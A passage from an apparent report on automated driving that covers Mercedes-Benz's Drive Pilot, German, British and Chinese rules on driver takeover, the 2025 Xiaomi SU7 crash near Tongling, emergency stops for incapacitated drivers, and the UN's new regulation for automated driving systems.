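Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so it goes to Level 0. This rules out an automatic drop from Level 3 to Level 2, which the driver could easily miss. The car may still reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver get used to driving again, and it must leave automatic emergency braking on.

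### How Drive Pilot worked

Germany's vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and Mercedes-Benz brought it to Nevada and California in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report calls Drive Pilot the first mass-produced Level 3 system that drivers could legally use on the road. Honda introduced a Level 3 system earlier in Japan, though on a very small scale. Fortune (July 2021) described the Honda Legend as a rare exception to the Level 2 systems then on sale.

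| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h at first, later 95 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) |
| Roads | Approved motorways | Certain highways in California and Nevada |
| Price | Option costing €5,000 to €9,000 | $2,500 a year |

Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that, in the US, Drive Pilot worked only in daylight and good weather, and only where the car could read the lane markings. EVMagz reports that it also needed a vehicle ahead to follow.

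The driver switched Drive Pilot on with buttons on the rim of the steering wheel, which lit up white when the system was available and turquoise when it was driving. The system used the white light to suggest the shift to automated driving, and the driver approved it by pressing a button. When the driver had to take over again, the lights turned red and a message told her to do so. If she did nothing, the warnings escalated, with sounds and tugs on the seat belt.

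The driver had ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, the minimum under Regulation 157. At the later German limit of 95 km/h, the car would travel 264 metres in that time. According to Mercedes-Benz, if the driver still hadn't responded, the car braked to a standstill with its hazard lights on, then called the emergency services and unlocked the doors so that rescuers could get in.

Drive Pilot called for help automatically when the driver did not respond, in case the driver was having a medical emergency. Like Sheridan's approval and veto rules, it treated every silent driver alike, but its response suited the worst case. The call could save a driver who had had a stroke, and would only embarrass one who had been absorbed in a film.

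### Withdrawal from the market

By December 2026, both German carmakers that had sold Level 3 cars had dropped the feature from their updated flagship models. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January and later removed it from the updated EQS. BMW doesn't offer its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, on the updated 7 Series.

Mercedes-Benz gave two main reasons. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller, quoted by Dnistran, said the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers when a more useful one was a few years away. The company also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the US was complicated. Dnistran adds that Drive Pilot was very expensive to build.

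BMW's reasons are similar. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW is continuing development nonetheless, Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

Other carmakers made little progress with Level 3. Honda leased only 100 of its Level 3 Legends and ended production of the model soon afterwards. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025.

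It is unclear whether Mercedes-Benz will return to Level 3, because the company has given conflicting answers. WardsAuto reports plans for a future Level 3 system that would work at up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the UN limit. In an interview published in June by Dickmann (2026), Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz said the company was not giving up on Level 3 and that customers could expect a faster version in the next few years. But in November, according to 凤凰网, the company's technology chief Jörg Burzer said it would improve its Level 2 systems and then go straight to Level 4, with cars in series production after 2030. Burzer's remarks are the most recent, but 凤凰网 reports them second-hand. The company may have changed its plan, or 凤凰网 may have summarized his remarks loosely.

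In the meantime, Mercedes-Benz is selling more capable driver assistance. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a motorway feature, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and can start lane changes by itself. The driver must always be ready to take over. The US version follows in spring 2027. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) compares it with General Motors' Super Cruise.

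This feature leaves more of the responsibility with the driver than Drive Pilot does, although it appears to do more. It works at higher speeds and outside traffic jams, but the driver must keep watching the road and is not promised ten seconds' notice before having to take over.

When the companies withdrew in 2026, none cited drivers failing to answer transition demands as a reason. The withdrawals are good evidence that customers would not pay much to read email in slow traffic, but they provide very little evidence about whether Level 3 is safe. Fortune reported in 2021 that BMW had cited safety concerns when it postponed an earlier plan to offer Level 3 in the iX.

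The commercial problem is connected to safety, though. Restricting the system to low speeds, dry roads and times when there is a vehicle ahead makes it much easier for the car to drive without the driver's help, but it also limits how often the driver can use the system. A carmaker that removes these restrictions to attract customers has to make the car much better at driving without help.

### The driver's duty in Germany

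Regulation 157 governs the car and leaves the driver's duties to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act has included rules for Level 3 since 2017. Under the Act, whoever switches on the system and uses it is still the driver, even while the car steers and brakes. SAE would call this person a fallback-ready user.

The driver may turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she has to stay alert enough to take over. She must do so "without delay" when the system asks her to, or when she notices, or obvious circumstances should make her notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. For example, if the car is driving into thick fog and the system hasn't reacted, she must take over even if no chime has sounded.

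The Act doesn't set a limit in seconds. In German law, "without delay" generally means without culpable hesitation, so whether she responded in time depends on what she could reasonably have done. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 don't entitle her to finish her email. If she sees the red light, types for another eight seconds and then takes the wheel, the car has worked as intended, but she has probably breached her duty.

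After a crash, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims regardless of fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she was not at fault. She has a good case if she used the system as intended and responded promptly. When an automated driving function causes the damage, the Act raises the limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million. If the car was defective, the insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

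In Germany, the victim of an accident that happens while Drive Pilot is on can claim from the keeper's insurer without first proving anything about the software. 凤凰网 reports that Mercedes-Benz took full responsibility for such accidents, which is too simple a description of the German rules. To convict the driver of a crime, prosecutors would have to show that she was personally at fault, for instance because she had ignored a demand to take over.

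The car's records would be important evidence in such a case. Regulation 157 requires the car to log when the system was switched on and off, when and why each transition demand began, and when a minimal risk manoeuvre started. The time stamps need to be accurate only to within one second. That is enough to show that a driver ignored a demand for ten seconds, but it may not show whether she took over just before or just after an impact.

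### The driver's protection in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead gives the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised system is driving. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company that the government has authorised to answer for the system is responsible. The user-in-charge keeps the duties that don't depend on how the car is driving, such as having insurance.

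The Act defines a transition demand as a call for the user to take control by the end of a set period. The period must be long enough for the user to get ready, and the car must keep driving itself throughout. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the period must last.

The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution as a driver until she takes control or the transition period runs out, whichever comes first. After that she can be prosecuted, even if the car is still steering itself to a stop.

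| | Germany | Britain, once the rules are in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before a demand | She may look away but must react to obvious problems | She is immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
| During the demand | She must take over without delay | She stays immune until she takes control or the period ends |
| After the time runs out | She has broken her duty unless she has an excuse, such as sudden illness | Her immunity has ended |

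If her car's transition period were ten seconds, the commuter who types for eight more seconds would therefore be better protected in Britain. The British rule is easier for drivers to understand because they know when their protection ends. The German rule gives them more reason to respond early, which is useful if they need part of the transition period to look around.

These British protections do not apply yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but the scheme for authorising cars needs further regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a driver in Britain in December 2026 can't legally take her attention off the road in her own car, whatever its manufacturer calls the system.

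Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. As in Germany, the victim doesn't have to wait for a court to decide whether the human or the software was at fault.

### Is a distracted driver a safe fallback?

The main objection to Level 3 is that drivers who have been encouraged to stop paying attention must then understand a traffic situation within seconds. Some will be too slow. In the calculation from Liang and colleagues' figures, about 12 drivers in 1,000 would miss a ten-second deadline, not counting any who had fallen asleep.

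Supporters of Level 3 can reply that the car doesn't need every driver to respond. It keeps driving during the takeover demand, handles emergencies itself, and stops if nobody takes over. Inagaki and Sheridan criticised SAE's definition of Level 3 as incomplete, and Regulation 157 fills an important gap by making the automatic stop compulsory. The 12 drivers in 1,000 would be in a stationary car with its hazard lights on, which is far better than a moving car with nobody in control.

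This argument is strong for slow traffic. In a jam at 60 km/h or less, the vehicles behind are also moving slowly, and a car that stops in its lane is a fairly ordinary obstacle. The argument is less convincing at 130 km/h, because a stationary car on a fast motorway is a serious hazard, and a lane change towards the hard shoulder requires a gap in the traffic and working sensors. A car travelling at 130 km/h also has about 4.7 times as much kinetic energy as at 60 km/h, since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

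The reply also covers only drivers who don't respond, and a driver who responds too quickly may be in more danger. Suppose the commuter hears the chime, grabs the wheel, looks at the road and takes control after three seconds. The system switches off, so the automatic stop no longer protects her, but she may not yet know why the car asked for help or that a motorcycle is beside her. If she needs the 40 seconds that Schwarz mentions to drive steadily again, a car at 130 km/h will travel more than 1.4 km before she does.

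The attentiveness check in Regulation 157 only partly solves this problem, because a camera can show where the driver is looking but not what she has understood. When the demand to take over isn't urgent, the regulation could reasonably require her to look at the road for longer before the system switches off. That would delay a driver who has understood the situation and wants to act, so the longer minimum should not apply when she steers or brakes firmly with her hands on the wheel.

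In some failures, neither the driver nor the automatic stop would be a reliable backup. If the system doesn't detect that it has reached its limits, it issues no demand for the driver to take over. If a severe failure damages the steering or brakes, the minimal risk manoeuvre may not work as designed. For this reason, Level 3 cars need backup steering, braking and power. WardsAuto names these as the main things Mercedes-Benz would have to add to its Level 2 system to reach Level 3.

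The case for Level 3 seems good at traffic-jam speeds, because the car can cope with almost everything and a stop does little harm. At 130 km/h, the case depends much more on how well drivers take over when they do respond. The logs that Regulation 157 requires could help show how well they do this, since they record each demand, how it ended and whether the car detected a collision. But new flagship models no longer have Drive Pilot or Personal Pilot, so fewer drivers in Europe will produce such records.

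## The Xiaomi SU7 crash and China's rules on takeover

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway near Tongling in Anhui province, eastern China, and caught fire. The driver and her two passengers, all university students, died. They had set out from Wuhan to sit a recruitment exam for public-sector jobs, according to the Shanghai Observer (上观新闻) report *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025). The driver, who was using a Level 2 system, had two to four seconds to take over. UN Regulation 157 normally gives Level 3 drivers at least ten seconds, but Level 2 drivers have no such guarantee.

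Chinese regulators began tightening their rules on driver assistance a month before the crash. Afterwards they went much further, issuing mandatory safety standards for Level 2 and for Levels 3 and 4 by August 2026.

### The last seventeen minutes

Xiaomi published a timeline three days after the crash. Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident* gives a translation of it. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), a Level 2 feature that steers, controls speed and follows the navigation route.

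| Time | Event | Time from the hazard alert |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on, with the car at 116 km/h | 17 min 7 s before |
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction | 16 min 7 s before |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel | 7 min 36 s before |
| 22:44:24 | Alert to an obstacle ahead, and the car begins to slow | 0 |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° to the left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way | 1 s after |
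| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1° to the right and the pedal at 38% | 2 s after |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier | 2 to 4 s after |
| 22:44:28 | The car triggers an automatic emergency call | 4 s after |

The driver therefore had two to four seconds before impact from the alert, and one to three seconds from when she took over. News reports have given the first interval as two seconds, at most three, or two to four, because Xiaomi gave only a range for the time of impact. The published times are also in whole seconds, so each interval could be off by nearly a second.

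It matters which end of the range is right. The car slowed from 116 to about 97 km/h, averaging 29.6 metres per second if it slowed steadily. Xiaomi had advertised a stopping distance of 35.5 metres from 100 km/h. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so stopping from 116 km/h would take 35.5 × 1.16², or about 48 metres.

| | If the impact came after 2 seconds | If it came after 4 seconds |
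|---|---|---|
| Distance to the barrier at the alert | 59 m | 118 m |
| Distance needed with full braking at the alert | 48 m | 48 m |
| Distance needed with full braking one second later | 80 m | 80 m |

With two seconds' warning, the car could have stopped in time only if it had braked fully by itself as soon as it gave the alert. With four seconds, the driver could also have stopped it by braking fully when she took over. These figures assume ideal grip and brakes that work instantly, so the real margins were smaller.

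She reacted quickly, whereas drivers who had been playing a game in Stanton and colleagues' simulator typically took more than three seconds to begin braking. She may already have been watching the road, or seen the barrier before the alert. The roadworks had closed her side of the motorway and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway, which is on the left in China, so she may have been trying to follow the diversion when she first turned the wheel. That would have been reasonable if she had understood the layout but not realised how little room she had.

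The alert, "Please be aware of obstacles ahead", was neither a suggested shift nor a transition demand. It contained no instruction to take over and did not make clear whether the car would stop. The car had begun to slow, and about a second later the driver took over, moving it from Level 2 to Level 0. Xiaomi's timeline can't show whether the car would have stopped in time if she had not taken over.

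### What is established and what is disputed

Almost everything public about the final minutes comes from Xiaomi. The company gave its data to the police on 31 March, and its founder, Lei Jun, said the next day that it had not yet had access to the car, as China Daily reported. The police had not published their findings by 7 April and do not appear to have done so since. In *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an article in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of an international association for intelligent vehicles, objected that a carmaker in this position can choose which data to disclose.

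Reports agree that NOA was on, that roadworks had closed the carriageway and that the driver took over just before the impact. The impact speed is less certain than headlines suggest, because Xiaomi gave 97 km/h as the last speed the system could confirm before the collision. The car may have been going more slowly at impact.

The driver's attention is also uncertain. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports that she had her hands off the wheel for an undisclosed time in the eight minutes before the crash. The timeline records one alert about her hands, more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle alert, but not how she responded. An alert that early is poor evidence of what she was doing at 22:44.

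Zhang called the car's braking clearly inadequate and blamed automatic emergency braking, which did not activate. The car lost only 19 km/h, so it slowed at between an eighth and a quarter of the rate its advertised stopping distance implies. But Xiaomi had said that its emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers and stones, and TechNode adds guardrails. If so, the function may have worked as designed, but the design left out the kind of object a car is most likely to meet at roadworks.

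Some commentators pointed out that this version of the SU7 had no lidar, a laser sensor that measures the shape and distance of objects and works better than cameras in the dark. Lidar might have detected the barrier sooner, but no published test shows that it would have.

The victims' families have asked why the doors jammed after the collision, according to Yicai Global's *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash*. The answer could explain why nobody survived, but it is unrelated to the takeover.

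### Why the car owed her no notice

TechNode compares the few seconds before the crash with Chinese guidelines from September 2024, which suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. A Level 2 car doesn't have to meet that figure. Zhang Kangkang, a vehicle specialist from Tsinghua University, told 南方都市报 that takeover time is a Level 3 concept because it marks when responsibility for driving passes to the human, who is always responsible at Level 2.

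In practice, a Level 2 driver has to notice the system's mistakes before the system detects them. Kang Lin, who tests these systems professionally, was travelling at 90 km/h when the car mistook a damaged "slow" sign with flashing red lights for a red traffic light and braked hard. Kang had seen the sign from a distance, guessed what would happen, and already had a foot over the accelerator. 上观新闻 points out that few drivers know the systems that well.

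The driver in Tongling may have expected more help than Level 2 offers, though nobody has published evidence of what she believed. 南方都市报 reports that Xiaomi had promoted NOA at a launch event as able to avoid roadworks. The car had also driven for 17 minutes and twice alerted her about her attention, which could have led her to expect timely warnings of any serious danger. She didn't own the car, so she may never have seen its manual or safety training.

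Yang Shengbing of Wuhan University of Technology sees a commercial reason for the confusion. Yang told 南方都市报 that carmakers label systems close to Level 3 as Level 2 because the driver then carries the main responsibility. A buyer may pay for a system that feels like Level 3 without getting the warning that Level 3 would bring.

### Signs, advertisements and software updates

The magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊, 2025) reported that in early April 2025, motorways in Anhui, Jiangsu and Zhejiang displayed a new message warning of roadworks ahead and instructing drivers to switch off driver assistance. This is a suggested shift to Level 0 that comes from the road instead of the car. It can reach the driver kilometres before the barrier, while she has time to act. However, the sign cannot detect whether she has read it, and if she hasn't, the car stays at Level 2.

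Lin Zhigui, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, told the magazine that maps already mark roadworks and that cars will use this information in future. A car travelling at 116 km/h that received it two kilometres before the roadworks could give the driver about a minute's warning.

At a meeting on 16 April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating in advertisements, according to Cailian Press' *MIIT* (2025). Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reports that advertisements for driver assistance may not use either term. According to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*, police warned that false claims could bring fines of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement.

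The ministry also restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers' cars. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), which relies on media reports, describes a general requirement that carmakers get approval before sending updates to cars they have sold. Energy Connects describes a narrower rule, under which carmakers report every update but need approval only for major changes. The rule dates from a February 2025 notice, before the crash, so the crash is a better explanation for the stricter enforcement than for the rule itself.

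### Driver monitoring and the recall

In August 2025 the ministry and the market regulator published *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), a notice on recalls, production checks and advertising. Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver-Assistance Safety Risks* (2025) describes its measures as proposals. Under the notice, a car must closely monitor a driver who is using driver assistance. If she lets go of the wheel or falls asleep, the car must respond promptly with measures such as:

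- a spoken warning
- vibration in the steering wheel
- a limit on speed
- pulling over
- disabling the feature

The notice gives no times and does not require the measures to come in this order, so a car could disable its steering while it is still moving with an unconscious driver. The American insurance institute's sequence avoids this danger by stopping the car first. The notice is stricter about driver monitoring. Carmakers must not let drivers switch it off or build software that does so, and regulators may treat weak monitoring as a defect.

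In September the regulator announced that Xiaomi was recalling 116,887 standard SU7s, the version in the crash. According to its notice, translated in *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), the fault is insufficient "recognition, warning, or handling" of extreme situations while the motorway feature is on, and a collision becomes more likely if the driver does not intervene in time. Xiaomi fixed the cars with a remote software update.

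The recall notice doesn't mention the Tongling crash, so it isn't a finding about the cause. It shows that a Level 2 warning can be legally inadequate even though no rule sets its length. Although the driver has to supervise, the regulator can still require the carmaker to improve how the system recognises hazards and warns the driver about them.

In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which a victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer when the driver's fault and a defect in a driver-assistance car combine to cause harm. Courts may also order a company to hand over complete records of the drive, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the rules. This partly addresses Zhang Xiang's objection, but only for cases that reach a court.

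### The mandatory standard for Level 2

Regulators have approved and published China's first mandatory standard for these systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will cover a large part of the market. About 70% of new passenger cars in China had combined driver assistance in 2026, and over 30% had a version of NOA, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

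Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists three kinds of system in the standard: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted, which includes NOA. The standard also sets requirements for data recording, communication between car and driver, instructions and user training. Recording would help settle arguments like those over the SU7's last four seconds. Training is useful only if it reaches whoever is driving, and training only for buyers would not have reached the driver in Tongling.

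To supplement the standard, four agencies in August 2026 began a year of checks on whether carmakers have properly tested their driver assistance, whether their marketing matches what the cars can do, and whether they keep the logs that investigators need.

### GB 44721-2026: the standard for Levels 3 and 4

On 4 August 2026 the ministry announced a second mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which regulators had issued on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, other than automated parking systems. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

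*L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports the ministry's summary of the standard. The system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human, and several other requirements cover changes between automation levels.

**Activation and exit** must both be safe, and the car must signal whether the system is ready, active or switching off. With a "ready" signal, the car suggests a shift to automated driving, as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot does with a white light. A clear exit signal matters more, because a driver who misses it may think the car is still driving. The draft revision of China's traffic law would also require manufacturers to prevent activation outside the conditions the system is designed for.

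A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. A driver who is reading can pass this check, but it should detect one who is asleep. The ministry's summary does not extend this requirement to Level 4.

The standard's rules on minimal risk strategy set out when and how the car must start to reduce the risk by itself. Under the February 2026 draft, the driver had to respond promptly to a takeover request, and if she didn't, the system had to begin reducing the risk automatically, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Regulation 157 has a similar rule.

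Manufacturers must clearly tell users the level of automation, what the system can and can't do, how it controls the car and when the user's role changes. Besides the manual, they can use their websites and the car's screen. The screen is the most promising of these for handovers and takeovers because it can show the information when it applies, and to someone borrowing the car as well as the owner.

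Testers will review the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the vehicle, then confirm the results with track, road and simulator tests. In the ministry's view, the standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN's new global rules on automated driving. The ministry's summary gives no minimum notice for a takeover, so it can't be used to compare how many seconds the Chinese rules and Regulation 157 give drivers.

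None of this would have applied to the SU7, which was at Level 2. If a Level 3 car met the same closed carriageway, its system would have to handle the barrier or stop, and a late response from the driver would not by itself lead to a crash.

China has not yet settled who is responsible for a Level 3 car's driving. The legislature published a draft traffic law for comment in August 2026 that would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the automated function is active. The draft would treat a car with only driver assistance as an ordinary car. Read literally, it would keep the manufacturer responsible while a driver ignores a takeover request, as long as the system is still driving. By contrast, Britain's law ends the driver's immunity when the transition period runs out.

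### The first two Level 3 approvals

China gave two Level 3 electric saloon models conditional approval in December 2025, before the mandatory standard existed. Changan's model may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing. The other, from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Each must stay in a single lane.

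These limits fit a pilot scheme that four ministries set up in November 2023. Approved cars drive only in designated areas, and the manufacturer applies together with the organisation that will operate them. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023) explains that a safety officer must sit in the driver's seat. A request to take over therefore goes to a professional, as it did in the company records that Liang and colleagues reviewed. Good results from the pilots would be encouraging evidence about the automation, but little evidence of how well a private owner who has been answering email would take over.

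That difference could soon matter, because Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told 蔺 that Level 3 would reach large scale between late 2026 and 2027. If he is right, Chinese carmakers will be selling Level 3 to ordinary drivers just after Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped it from their updated flagships.

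## Acting without approval: emergency stops, incapacitated drivers and Level 4

At Levels 2 and 3, a car normally warns the driver and stops by itself only if she doesn't respond. An unconscious driver can't respond, and a driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so in both cases the vehicle has to reach safety without anyone's approval. The case is harder when a driver is awake and asks for control, but the car delays giving it to her.

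### When the driver stops responding

Emergency-stop assistance brings a car to a halt when its driver no longer seems able to drive. Volkswagen has sold a version called Emergency Assist since the mid-2010s. It combines functions such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, and it works in stages:

1. The car tracks how long it has been since the driver last steered, braked or accelerated.
2. When that time passes a threshold, the car warns her with a message and a sound.
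3. If she still does nothing, it jolts the brakes to rouse her.
4. It then switches on the hazard lights, keeps to its lane and brakes to a standstill. Some versions can also move to a slower lane if traffic allows.

The driver can cancel the stop by steering, braking or accelerating.

A lack of input is only indirect evidence that something is wrong. A healthy driver on a straight, empty motorway may do very little for a long time, especially with cruise control on. Conversely, a driver having a seizure may press the accelerator, which looks like normal driving and could cancel a stop already under way. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes and posture would help tell these cases apart.

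The car has much less time if she was driving manually. Suppose the commuter faints at 100 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and her car is 1.8 metres wide and points 1° away from straight ahead. It drifts sideways at 27.8 × sin 1°, or about 0.49 metres per second. With 0.85 metres of room on each side, it crosses the lane marking in less than two seconds, before any warning sequence could finish. At Level 2 the car is already steering, but after manual driving, lane keeping has to step in and hold the car in its lane while the system checks whether she can respond.

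UN Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to stop if the driver doesn't respond to the regulation's warning sequence. For manual driving, UN Regulation 79, on steering, allows a "risk mitigation function", which steers the car for a limited time to bring it to a stop once the car has confirmed that the driver is unresponsive. Regulation 79 sets conditions for the function but doesn't require carmakers to fit it.

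Some current Subaru models stop in their lane if the driver loses consciousness. On 18 October 2026, Subaru showed a test car that detected a problem with the driver and pulled over to the roadside instead, according to News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System*. Subaru plans to offer this in production cars by the end of the decade. The staged demonstration shows that the car can carry out the manoeuvre, but not how often it would mistake a healthy driver for an ill one.

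An emergency stop does not raise the car to Level 3 or 4, even if the driver has fainted, because SAE International bases the level on the roles the design intends. SAE also reserves the term "failure mitigation strategy" for vehicles with Level 3 features and above, although it acknowledges that some Level 2 cars make a similar stop. The stop is an enforced shift as this report uses the term, because the car takes over steering and braking without the driver's consent. It is also one of the few handovers that the automation starts, as in the heart attack example in Lu and colleagues' classification.

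### When a Level 4 feature reaches its limit

A Level 4 feature must reach safety unaided when it fails or is about to leave its design domain. In SAE's example, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help.

A car may be designed to limit its speed or steering while it gets to safety, and it may drive for a while outside its normal domain. If the main electrical supply fails, it can use a backup. A fleet vehicle might drive itself back to its depot. SAE accepts a stop in the lane when the fault or the surroundings leave no better option. The vehicle may also have a separate function that stops it where it is if the automation itself is disabled, for example because the backup power fails too.

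Whether the car can ask someone to drive depends on how it is built.

| | Private car with a driver's seat | Robotaxi without driving controls |
|---|---|---|
| As the limit approaches | It may suggest that the passenger drive | It has no driver to ask, so it must stay within its domain or stop |
| If nobody takes over | It stops safely | It stops safely |
| After the stop | The passenger can drive on if she is fit | Staff have to assist it remotely or come to it |
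| Main cost of stopping | She arrives late | Passengers are stranded, and the vehicle may block traffic until help comes |

The private car's question only suggests a shift, but it creates a risk that the robotaxi doesn't have. A passenger who has just woken, like the people in Tomzig and colleagues' study, might say yes before she is fit to drive. A Level 3 car may not be able to manage without its driver, but a Level 4 car can stop on its own, so it should require much better evidence that the passenger is ready. SAE even allows designers to prevent users from taking over during the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash.

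### Level 4 in private cars

By December 2026, no major carmaker appeared to be selling private buyers a car that could drive itself at Level 4 on ordinary roads. The clearest exception is parking. In 2022, German authorities approved a driverless valet-parking system from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch at Stuttgart airport. The owner gets out at a drop-off area, and the car drives itself to a space. Nobody is in the driver's seat to give approval, but the car moves slowly and can simply stop.

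The European Commission amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026. The amendment revised the definition of automated valet parking and widened the rules beyond "dual mode" vehicles, which can either drive themselves or have a human driver.

Several companies have announced cars that would do more:

- Tensor, a Californian company, presented a Level 4 car for private owners in August 2025, with a steering wheel that folds away. It planned the first deliveries for the second half of 2026.
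- Lucid said in October 2025 that it would develop Level 4 cars for private buyers with the chipmaker Nvidia.
- Tesla presented the Cybercab in October 2024 as a car that private buyers could own as well as a taxi. The version it showed had no steering wheel or pedals.
- Mercedes-Benz is aiming for Level 4 cars in series production after 2030, according to 凤凰网's second-hand report.

These are plans, and carmakers have often missed their dates for automated driving. Even a privately owned car may have no driver to ask, as with the Cybercab. If the car has no steering wheel, its owner would depend on its fallback as much as a taxi passenger does.

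### When the driver wants control and the car delays

SAE allows a Level 4 feature, unlike a Level 3 one, to delay giving back control in order to smooth the transition or prevent a hazard.

One of SAE's examples is a car in a tight curve. If the automation disengaged immediately, the steering could change abruptly, so it can instead reduce its control gradually as the user's steering shows that she is fully engaged.

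The other is a convoy of vehicles driving fast with small gaps. Suppose the commuter's car is travelling at 100 km/h, 10 metres behind a lorry, and she asks to drive. If she were in control when the lorry braked hard, and needed one second to react, she would cover about 28 metres before she began to brake. She would hit the lorry even if she then braked as hard as it did. The automation can follow this closely only because it reacts much faster, so it should leave the convoy before it gives her control, to protect her and everyone behind her.

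A delay is much more dangerous when the car has misjudged the driver. Suppose she is alone in a Level 4 car on an open road and smells burning plastic. She asks for control so that she can pull over, but the camera classifies her as asleep and the car drives on. A similar error was reported in 2022, when a Chinese motoring blogger complained that an XPeng car had repeatedly treated him as drowsy because he has small eyes. At Level 2, such an error deprives the driver of a feature, but in the burning car it could kill her.

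SAE's scheme partly remedies this by letting a Level 4 user ask the car to bring itself to a safe stop. A vehicle without driving controls might have an emergency lever for this purpose. The user doesn't need to be fit to drive for the car to stop safely, so there is little reason to make a stop depend on the camera's assessment of the user. The car may still need to choose where to stop, since stopping on a level crossing would be worse than driving on for a few seconds.

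J3016 sets no maximum for the delay. In practice, a car should tell the user that it has received her request and why it is waiting, because someone who gets no response may pull at the wheel or try to get out.

### The UN's general regulation

UN Regulation 185 is newer and broader than Regulation 157, covering automated driving systems in general, including those that need no human backup. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the new rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

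The UN's vehicle forum voted for global rules on self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, in two versions with the same technical requirements. Under Regulation 185, countries that join would recognise each other's approvals. Under Global Technical Regulation 26, each country puts the requirements into its own law, which suits the United States' system of self-certification. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all backed the rules.

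Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, the draft will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules divide features into two kinds. The first kind needs a "fallback user", like a Level 3 feature. The system must check that this user is ready before it transfers control, and if nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The second kind must reach that condition without relying on a user, like a Level 4 feature. The mitigated risk condition resembles SAE's minimal risk condition, and the requirement to reach it serves the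 same purpose as the minimal risk manoeuvre in Regulation 157.

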